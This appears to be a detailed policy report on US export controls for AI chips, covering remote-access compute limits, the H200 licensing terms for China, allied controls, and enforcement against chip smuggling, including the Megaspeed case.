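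The answer matters because the EAR forbid companies to use, service or resell an item they know was exported illegally. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reassured "bona fide" data center operators in guidance dated May 31, 2026 that they did not have to stop using chips they already had. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items to Country Group* notes that BIS did not define the term and that the reassurance lasts only "until further notice". An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion when it signed its contracts therefore has some protection, but BIS can withdraw it at any time.

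### What 12,000,000 TPP can compute

The limit equals about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. It allows fewer of the newer chips. Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 rack contains a slightly faster version of the B300, with a TPP of 60,000 per chip. The limit allows two of these racks but only one 72-chip Rubin rack. A third GB300 rack would bring the total TPP to almost 13 million, which is over the limit.

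To convert the limit into training, take the 16-bit speed of the H100, 989 trillion operations a second, and assume that the chips sustain 40 percent of it for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

757 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Chip | TPP | Chips within the limit | 16-bit training operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
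| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 85 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

The last column falls because TPP is based on each chip's speed in its best format, not its 16-bit speed. A developer that trains in 8-bit format would get about twice as many operations from the H100s, or 5.2 × 10²⁴. The limit is therefore strictest for customers who rent the newest chips and train in 16 bits.

DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a total TPP of 32 million, 2.7 times the limit. The company reported that training V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours, or 57 days on that cluster. A cluster at the limit, with 757 H100s, would take about five months, since an H100 has the same arithmetic speed as an H800. The limit would therefore have delayed a model of V3's size by only about three months. It would in practice prevent a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights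 (its finished parameters). Such a run would take more than ten years on a cluster at the limit, and finishing it in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s.

The limit also restricts running finished models. DeepSeek disclosed in early 2025 that its public service for V3 and a related reasoning model used an average of about 227 eight-chip servers, or about 1,800 H800s, which is 2.4 times the limit. A Chinese company can serve a modest number of foreign customers from a single rented site, but it needs a license or several unconnected sites to run a popular product.

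The limit of 12 million TPP restricts how fast a customer can compute, but not for how long. A customer that stays just below it can perform 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year on H100s in 16-bit format. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations, so a fixed limit will allow better models over time.

### How a customer could split the total

A Chinese company that wanted ten times the limit could look for ten data centers, though whether this helps depends on what it wants to compute. Ten separate sites are about as good as one for running finished models, testing many small models and generating training data, because these tasks divide easily into independent jobs.

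A single large training run is harder to divide, because the chips must keep combining their corrections to the model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, each round of corrections in 16-bit format is 140 gigabytes. A site with 757 H100s would take about 6 seconds to process 4 million tokens, but sending its corrections over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take nearly two minutes, so the chips would be idle about 95 percent of the time. But in 2023 a Google DeepMind team showed on small models that groups of chips could train separately for 500 steps before exchanging results, with little loss of quality. In this example, the chips would spend two minutes exchanging results for every 47 minutes of training. Ten sites could then perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, and reaching 10²⁶ in that time would take 39 sites.

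Ten sites that one operator ran as a unit would clearly be linked data centers, but it is much less certain that ten sites with unrelated operators would be. The customer's software would join the sites, but each operator might see only an ordinary tenant with heavy network traffic. The knowledge test protects an operator that has asked reasonable questions, and no operator has an obvious way to learn what the others have rented out. BIS could discover the arrangement by requiring all the operators to report their large Chinese customers, since ten reports naming the same parent company would stand out.

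Splitting a contract among subsidiaries is a less effective way to evade the control, because the test depends on the ultimate parent. It would work only if BIS counted each subsidiary as a separate entity, which would defeat the purpose of the parent test. Shell companies with hidden owners are a bigger problem, though an old one that affects every kind of export control. A firm that moves its headquarters out of China and has no Chinese parent may not be covered at all.

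The biggest gap is computing rented inside the United States. Section 744.24 applies when someone exports or reexports hardware or transfers it within a foreign country, so it does not cover chips that stay in a Virginia data center. The Carnegie Endowment thought Chinese companies were probably already renting computing in the United States too, but suggested that they preferred other countries because Washington can more easily collect intelligence at home. Now that renting abroad is restricted, they may find renting in the United States more attractive.

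Congress has considered a more direct approach. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items over the internet or a cloud service. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* traces the bill to a widespread view that BIS lacked this authority. If the bill became law, BIS could control the rental itself without having to treat a new tenant as a transfer of hardware.

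### How much Chinese companies rented, and what has changed

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that researchers have reasonably good figures for the chips that China makes and imports, but none for the computing power it rents. If cloud companies track the amount, they do not publish it. The best available estimate is a forecast from October 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that overseas data centers could supply roughly a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027 (Chan 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). If so, renting would add about half as much again to the computing power that China has at home.

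Sellers had begun to restrict their cloud customers' business with China before the rule. In early November, Nvidia reportedly told cloud customers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026), *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. After the rule took effect, some companies that sell Nvidia's chips refused to supply any cloud provider that would rent to Chinese firms, according to Stan (2026), *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, which cites a CNBC report based on two unnamed people. That is much stricter than the law, which allows about 760 H100s without a license under section 744.24. A seller cannot monitor how much a customer later rents out, so a flat ban is probably easier to enforce than a limit.

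Stan also reports that owners have put thousands of B300s up for sale, many originally intended for data centers with Chinese customers, and that Asian operators are looking for American tenants. The price of renting a B300 fell by about 7 percent in a month. This small drop suggests that other customers are taking up most of the capacity, though part of the month came before the rule.

The effects on Chinese developers appear to be larger. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026) quotes a December 2 Reuters report with more examples. The Chinese startup Z.AI was behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot AI, another startup, warned that without overseas computing the gap between its major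 releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Alibaba said it might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data center capacity. These are company statements and anonymous accounts from the rule's first two weeks, and companies with late models have a reason to blame the rule. But the accounts are consistent with one another and with the Carnegie Endowment's finding that the leading developers depended on rented chips.

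In the press release announcing the rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the administration argues that renting chips should not be a way around restrictions on buying them. This is persuasive as far as it goes, since a model trained in Malaysia is as useful to its owner as one trained in Shanghai. The press release states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. TechSpot reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted to the end. BIS, which is part of Commerce, will decide the license applications case by case, so if it is reluctant to restrict rentals, it could still approve many of them.

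Beijing calls the rule economic coercion and has threatened countermeasures. The more substantial criticism is that the rule will speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing to domestic suppliers, and Tencent is considering moving as much as half. That money will help Huawei and its competitors, which until now had to compete with rented Nvidia chips. It will not buy an equal amount of computing soon, because Chinese chipmakers have only a small fraction of Nvidia's production capacity and need time to build more factories.

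## Deciding which buyers need a license and on what terms

The remote-access control depends on what a data center does with its chips, while other rules depend on where the chips are going or where the buyer's parent company is based. BIS requires a license for a sale that meets any of these tests. The table shows how they apply to an order of 1,000 H100s. The order's total TPP is 15.8 million, which exceeds the 12 million that a data center may rent to Chinese companies without a license.

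| Buyer | License needed? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| German cloud company in Germany, with German customers | No | No test applies |
| Malaysian cloud company in Malaysia | Yes | Destination |
| American cloud company in Malaysia, with American customers | No, if the seller files reports | Exclusion for US-headquartered buyers |
| ByteDance subsidiary in Germany | Yes | Parent company in China |
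| German cloud company in Germany, renting all 1,000 to Tencent | Yes | Use |

### Destination, headquarters and use

A destination test is simple for exporters, who know where they are sending a shipment, but it treats every buyer in a country alike. The November 2026 requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is less uniform because it exempts American-owned buyers. Microsoft can equip a data center in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. Washington has some reason to treat them differently, since it can demand records from an American parent company and fine it. But the risk of diversion depends on how carefully a company guards its chips and checks its customers, and ownership is only a rough guide to that.

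The Secretary of Commerce can add to the five countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security advisor. The Bureau of Industry and Security threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. Singapore first responded that it was reviewing the requirement, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

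The headquarters test dates from November 17, 2023. Before then, a Chinese company could have AI chips shipped to a subsidiary in any country to which exporting them did not require a license. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the test for the most powerful chips into the same section as its new worldwide license requirement. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced four months later that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could not tell whether the headquarters test had lapsed too. A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, confirmed that the test had applied all along.

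The uncertainty mattered because Chinese AI companies operating in countries such as Malaysia might have acquired advanced chips in the meantime, as Quartz (2026) reported. Anyone who sold to them without a license may have broken the law. CM Trade Law, a blog by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advised exporters to trace each customer's ultimate owners and to consider voluntarily disclosing past violations.

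Tracing a company's owners is harder than reading its shipping address, and a Singapore company that is 40 percent owned by a Chinese investor may have no Chinese parent. In September 2025, BIS issued a related ownership rule that applied the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities, but it suspended the rule that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027.

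A test based on how the buyer will use the chips most directly targets the government's concerns, such as weapons design or the training of advanced models by Chinese companies. It is also the hardest to check, because a rack of chips looks the same whatever it computes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can avoid reviewing every shipment by vetting the buyer once. Its October 2024 rule, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, let data centers in specified countries apply to become validated end users, which can receive controlled hardware without a separate license for each order. The Diffusion Rule would have built its company quotas on this status. In its guidance on those quotas, BIS wanted the owner of the chips to apply, even if another company ran the data center. Vetting takes more work at the start than excluding buyers by nationality, but it lets a careful Malaysian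 company earn the treatment that an American one gets automatically.

### The January 2026 terms for China

Before 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send AI chips to China under a presumption of denial. In 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers. The January 15, 2026 rule still requires a license but allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth limit covers ordinary graphics memory as well as HBM, so a designer cannot get under it by switching from one to the other.

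If Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H200s to Tencent for a data center in Shenzhen, it gives BIS the chip's specifications and explains any changes since the chip went on sale. The specifications include power consumption and link speed, though link speed has no limit of its own.

Nvidia must then certify that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity from chips of similar or better quality for American users. The capacity promise is demanding if taken literally, because TSMC makes the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips, including the B200 and B300, with closely related processes. Nvidia therefore has to show that the H200s are not taking the place of Blackwells that Americans would have bought.

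The volume cap limits total H200 shipments to China and Macau to half of what Nvidia has shipped to American users since the chip's launch. The Bureau of Industry and Security's introduction to the rule defines the cap by products shipped, while the regulation uses total TPP, but the two give the same limit for a single model. A chip designed only for China has no American sales, so its cap is zero.

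Tencent must describe how it will guard the building and screen its customers. If Tencent rents out computing, Nvidia must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China, Russia and six other countries. Military and intelligence users may not have access. A company that rents out computing also may not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop Tencent or Alibaba from publishing such a model for anyone to download, as both often do with their models.

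Before the chips leave the United States, an independent laboratory tests a sample that it chooses from each shipment. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. These tests would expose a seller that shipped faster chips than it had declared, but that is a minor risk with a product as well known as the H200. The conditions on who uses the chips matter more, and once the chips are in Shenzhen, BIS must rely largely on Tencent's assurances that it is meeting them. BIS says it will check the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but American checks on computers in China in the 1990s revealed little about how buyers used the machines.

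Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to cross the Pacific twice, and they incur a 25 percent duty when they enter the United States. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government collects the money as an import duty.

### Why the H200 qualifies and newer chips do not

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Its TPP is the same, and its memory delivers 4,800 gigabytes a second. The table compares it with other chips, using the manufacturers' published speeds.

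| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth, GB/s (limit 6,500) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | about 22,000 | No |

The MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200, is less than 1 percent below the TPP limit. BIS seems to have set the limit just above this particular chip, much as it set the 2022 limit just below the A100. The duty is even more specific. The tariff text, in a copy from the customs broker GOMSA (2026), covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, which fits the H200. A second pair of ranges, 20,800 to 21,100 and 5,800 to 6,200, fits the MI325X. An H100 would qualify for case-by-case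 review but avoid the duty, because its memory bandwidth is too low.

The limits on TPP and memory bandwidth alone would not keep Blackwell technology out of China. The B200 has two pieces of silicon, and a chip with half its processing performance and half its memory bandwidth would have a TPP of 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second, both below the limits. The volume cap would still block that chip unless Americans bought it too. BIS also says in the rule's summary that the policy covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule was published.

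The easier terms do not follow a Chinese company abroad. Alibaba, for example, faces different standards depending on how and where it gets its computing:

| What Alibaba wants | BIS's review standard |
|---|---|
| H200s for its data center in Hangzhou, shipped from the United States | Case by case, with the certifications |
| The same chips, shipped directly from Taiwan | Presumption of denial |
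| H200s for its own data center in Malaysia | Presumption of denial |
| More than 12 million TPP of rented computing in Malaysia | Case by case |
| B300s for Hangzhou | Presumption of denial |

Oddly, BIS is more willing to license H200s for Hangzhou than for a Malaysian site that American officials could probably inspect more easily. The rule does not explain the difference. One effect is that the chips keep passing through American customs and an American laboratory.

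### What reached China in 2026

BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year. The law keeps individual applications confidential, so most information about the results comes from company statements and unnamed sources. By May, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July the government was licensing more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). That month Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

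The best-documented refusals came from Beijing. In July, Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prioritize Chinese processors for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) explains that the American licenses allowed each company up to about 100,000, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland.

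Hong Kong was a convenient place to keep Nvidia's H200 chips while they awaited Beijing's approval to enter the mainland, because US export rules treat it as part of China and chips there can qualify for case-by-case review. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) carries a Reuters report, citing two people, that about 600,000 H200s were waiting there by early November. If all of them came under the January rule, the volume cap implies that American users had received at least 1.2 million.

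Nvidia's accounts suggest a much smaller trade. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $25,000 each, that is about 96,000 chips, whereas 600,000 would have cost $15 billion. Earlier sales cannot explain much of the gap if Kessler was right in July. Nvidia may not yet have counted some of the chips as sold, some may have come through other sellers, or the sources may have overestimated the stockpile.

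On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped these shipments and expected no more in its current forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The January rule remains in force, but Nvidia is no longer shipping the main product it covers to China.

Chinese companies still wanted the chips. At the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker Nvidia graphics cards that comply with the export limits, at a total list price of more than $35 billion. That is more than 14 times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter, though it counts orders rather than deliveries.

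### The argument over conditional sales

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months for the January policy. He argues that licensed sales preserve American influence in China's AI market, and that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market of its own, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). His argument depends partly on software, because programs written for Nvidia's chips need work before they run well on Huawei's. A Chinese developer that keeps using Nvidia therefore has less reason to switch, and Huawei loses both the sale and a customer who would help improve its software.

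Advocates of conditions can also argue that licensing gives Washington some control that a ban does not, because officials can learn who the buyers are, keep their purchases below those of American buyers and stop approving sales if relations worsen. The duty also raises money, up to $600 million on the $2.4 billion of sales if customs valued the chips at their sale price. BIS said little to justify the change beyond calling it necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and it did not assess what Chinese buyers could do with H200s. GAO found a similar omission when the government raised the computer thresholds in 2000.

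Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, thinks the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Opponents of the sales argue that China's developers have engineers, data and electricity but too few good chips, so each H200 eases the shortage that limits them most. A chip used to train a shopping assistant can later train a model for cyberattacks, and the US government cannot recall chips once they are in China.

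At a Senate hearing on December 3, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Both Huang and Amodei have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use them.

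The two sides disagree most about whether an American chip replaces a Chinese one or adds to it. If Huawei can sell every AI chip it makes, as the shortage suggests, an H200 mostly adds computing power in the short run. Huang's argument is stronger in the long run, when sales lost to Chinese chipmakers could pay for new Chinese factories. But his remedy depends on Beijing's cooperation. Although Washington permitted the sales, Chinese officials restricted imports and reserved inference work for domestic chips, which was creating the protected market that Huang warned about. He could reply that Beijing had learned from years of American restrictions not to rely on American chips.

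### Why other countries' controls matter

American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but they rely on foreign suppliers. TSMC makes the processors in Taiwan, South Korean companies make much of the HBM, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. If these companies sold freely to China, U.S. controls would cost American firms sales without denying China much.

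The Wassenaar Arrangement is a poor way to bring other governments into the controls. Every member, including Russia, must agree to add an item to its list, and additions are usually considered only once a year. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a 2025 study, estimates that an addition can take up to three years even in favorable conditions. The arrangement's founding document also forbids directing it against any particular state, and the AI chip controls mainly target China. Some like-minded governments now coordinate informally instead, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one".

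Allies can act alone, but most have narrower powers than the United States. EU law lets member states control unlisted goods for public security reasons, and the Netherlands used this power in June 2023 to require licenses for advanced chipmaking equipment. Japan imposed controls on 23 types of equipment that year under a 1949 law. But no ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. The EU also lacks a counterpart to the Entity List, so it has to use sanctions to restrict particular companies. Japan's list of restricted users covers only those involved in weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. China has built up its powers faster, with at least five new economic security laws since 2020.

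CSIS thinks enforcement staff and political will matter as well as legal powers, since the Dutch and Japanese controls show what willing governments can do with the laws they have. Allied companies have more to lose in China than many American ones, and China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that closer alignment with Washington would have consequences.

The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to fill gaps in other countries' controls. In December 2024 it extended the rule to certain foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American-origin chip. A chip counts as American for this purpose if its maker used American equipment, which CSIS believes is true of practically every chip in the world. A Dutch or Korean manufacturer may therefore need permission from the US government for a sale that its own government allows.

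The November 2026 rule further extends American oversight of foreign factories. If an advanced chip's designer is in a country subject to the license requirement, factories and packaging companies now have fewer ways to rebut the presumption that the chip is a controlled AI chip. Morrison Foerster notes that the location of the designer's ultimate parent can matter too. The license requirement now covers Singapore and Malaysia, so chip designers there may find it harder to place orders with TSMC.

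This approach works quickly because it doesn't need approval from foreign parliaments or Russia. But allied governments have to defend, at home and in Beijing, restrictions they did not choose, and their companies gain a reason to remove American parts from their products. After the October 2022 controls, an American official acknowledged that they would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". For finished AI chips that could take many years, because Nvidia and AMD are American and practically every factory that can make their designs uses American equipment. The risk is greater for chipmaking machines, because Dutch and Japanese companies already have much of the technology.

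## Finding and stopping chips that leave legal channels

Licensing works only when sellers apply for licenses and buyers tell the truth. Smugglers do neither, so officials have to look for missing chips after delivery, often with little idea where they went.

### What an enforcer can see after a sale

When an AI server leaves the United States, the exporter files a customs record that names the item, its value and the recipient. If BIS licensed the sale, it also has the application. But many servers ship directly from Asia and leave no American customs record. Few records show what happens to a server after delivery. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, explains that neither exporters nor Commerce officials can reliably tell who holds a chip or how they are using it. If the Malaysian owner of an eight-chip server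 resells it to someone in Shenzhen, BIS learns of the sale only if someone reports it or investigators come across it.

Sellers are supposed to catch bad buyers before shipping by checking names against the Entity List. According to CNAS, anyone can set up a shell company within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to uncover it and add it to the list. Sellers can also ask buyers for a written promise, which helps convict a buyer who lies but doesn't alert the seller to the lie. In one case, the Department of Justice alleges that a defendant acting for a company in Thailand ordered 750 servers for about $170 million and signed a certificate that they were not destined for China, when the conspirators had intended to send the chips there all along.

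Warning signs in the order itself are more useful. Grunewald (2026) observes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had any clear use for. A Bangkok firm reportedly received servers worth about $2.5 billion, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, when all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts. A seller could have noticed the problem by asking which building the servers were going to and how much power it had.

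BIS agents or the manufacturer's staff can also visit the data center and count the chips, but a count only shows where the hardware was that day. In a case CNAS describes, a smuggler reportedly installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data center to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. Inspectors could make this harder by checking serial numbers and returning without notice, if the host government let them. Even without such deception, a count doesn't show who is using the chips, which was also the weakness of American checks on computers in the 1990s.

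Shipment data could fill some of the gaps between visits. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) suggests that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export, reexport and change of ownership of a controlled chip. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* would add certified distributors, preapproved shipping companies and digital shipping documents. A dishonest owner could still file a false report, but BIS would have a named owner for each chip and could ask that owner to produce it.

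### A small agency and a large trade

CNAS put BIS's annual budget at $191 million in June 2025, including about $55 million for enforcement. At an assumed $250,000 per employee, including travel and offices, $55 million pays for about 220 people to cover everything from machine tools to chips. The United States exports about $2 trillion worth of goods a year, so BIS has less than $30 of enforcement money for every $1 million of exports, though most of those goods need no license. Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, reportedly imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware in about three years, more than 80 times the annual enforcement budget.

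The White House asked Congress for $313 million for BIS in fiscal 2026, a 64 percent increase. CNAS argues that the money would probably pay for itself in fines. It estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three reported deals.

### Prosecutions and penalties

Prosecutors usually act after the chips are gone. The 2018 act allows up to 20 years in prison for willful violations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose civil fines of up to twice the transaction's value. In February 2026, BIS announced that Applied Materials would pay $252 million for illegal exports of chipmaking equipment.

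Fines of this size should deter a large American company, which has assets to seize and customers to lose, but they matter less to a smuggler. Suppose someone buys chips for $100 million and resells them in China for $150 million. The maximum civil fine is twice the purchase price, or $200 million, so the fine alone makes the deal unprofitable on average only if the chance of paying it is above one in four. A foreign shell company with an empty bank account may never pay. The Chinese reseller faces even less risk, because selling these chips inside China is legal there.

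The firmest evidence of smuggling comes from guilty pleas. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Department of Justice says Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Much less seems to have reached China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts 1,776 chips that arrived there, based on the plea agreement. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would be worth about $53 million, a third of the $160 million.

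A much larger case involves Supermicro, an American server manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a Supermicro co-founder, with diverting servers to Chinese customers. The Department of Justice alleges that they fabricated documents, hid the true customers behind an intermediary and staged fake equipment to pass audits. According to the indictment, the intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth went to China in April and May 2025, and suggests that most of the rest did too.

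Insiders might help investigators catch such schemes earlier. CNAS proposes rewarding whistleblowers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. In April 2025, senators from both parties introduced a bill to do this. Rewards suit this trade because warehouse staff, accountants and shippers can all see when something is wrong, and because the government pays little unless it collects a fine.

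### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to establish that chips are missing. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after spotting signs of possible diversion, according to its November joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In the official chronology, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), Commerce asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month BIS agents and local police inspected a site in Singapore, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

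Nvidia then audited Megaspeed at the government's request. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and the auditors found about 86,000. Nvidia said it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, without saying how many were in the warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Chips in a warehouse would be consistent with either account, since a company may store them while it waits for a data center or before sending them elsewhere. Grunewald treats the evidence that Megaspeed smuggled chips as weaker than the evidence that it rented them to Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time.

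In November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List, as Revell reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026). The investigation had begun about two years earlier. A listing lets BIS cut a company off from American goods on suspicion, without proving a crime. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), no charges or court filings against Megaspeed were public on December 1.

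Congress is also investigating how the government handled the case. Unnamed officials told the *New York Times* that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025, before the case moved to the Justice Department. House Democrats have asked for records showing whether Commerce halted its inquiry. The two departments dispute accounts that the investigation stalled, and did not accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing in their statement.

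In May 2025, Nvidia chief Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of chips being diverted to China. On December 3, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Senators also questioned him about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence.

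Huang's admission settles Nvidia's public position on whether smuggling happens, but not whether Nvidia broke the law. That depends largely on what the company knew or chose not to find out. A Republican senator has therefore demanded the letters that would show what Commerce told Nvidia (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026). The committee has also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

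### How many chips smugglers have moved

The three available estimates cover different periods and use different units. An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so a B200 counts as about 2.3.

| Estimate | Period | Amount | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Simulation based on reported cases |
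| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Average of two simulations, one of chips leaving legal channels and one of sales in China |
| SemiAnalysis, December 2026 | Through late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | Minimum only | Comparison of shipments with installed chips; customs data |

CNAS simulated two routes, one through shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and the other through cloud companies that buy large lots and pass on part of them. The model repeatedly draws the number of companies and the size of their orders at random from plausible ranges, most of which come from journalism. The estimate would miss chips that travel by any other route, and could count a chip twice if a cloud company resold it through a shell company. As a separate check, the researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese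 marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. They call the data unreliable, and several sellers may have been advertising the same chips.

Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. For the export side, it added up publicly alleged diversions, discounted the total for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled it up for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the estimated number of vendors by their sales and added chips that buyers had obtained without a vendor, which gave a median of 700,000. Averaging the two estimates avoids counting the same chip both when it leaves a warehouse in Malaysia and when it goes on sale in Shenzhen. But the vendor method could still count a chip twice if one broker sold it to another.

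The largest uncertainty is what share of smuggling is detected. Suppose the known cases account for 150,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China. The true total is 1.5 million if those cases are a tenth of all smuggling, 600,000 if they are a quarter, and less than 190,000 if they are 80 percent. Epoch AI's central assumption is a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

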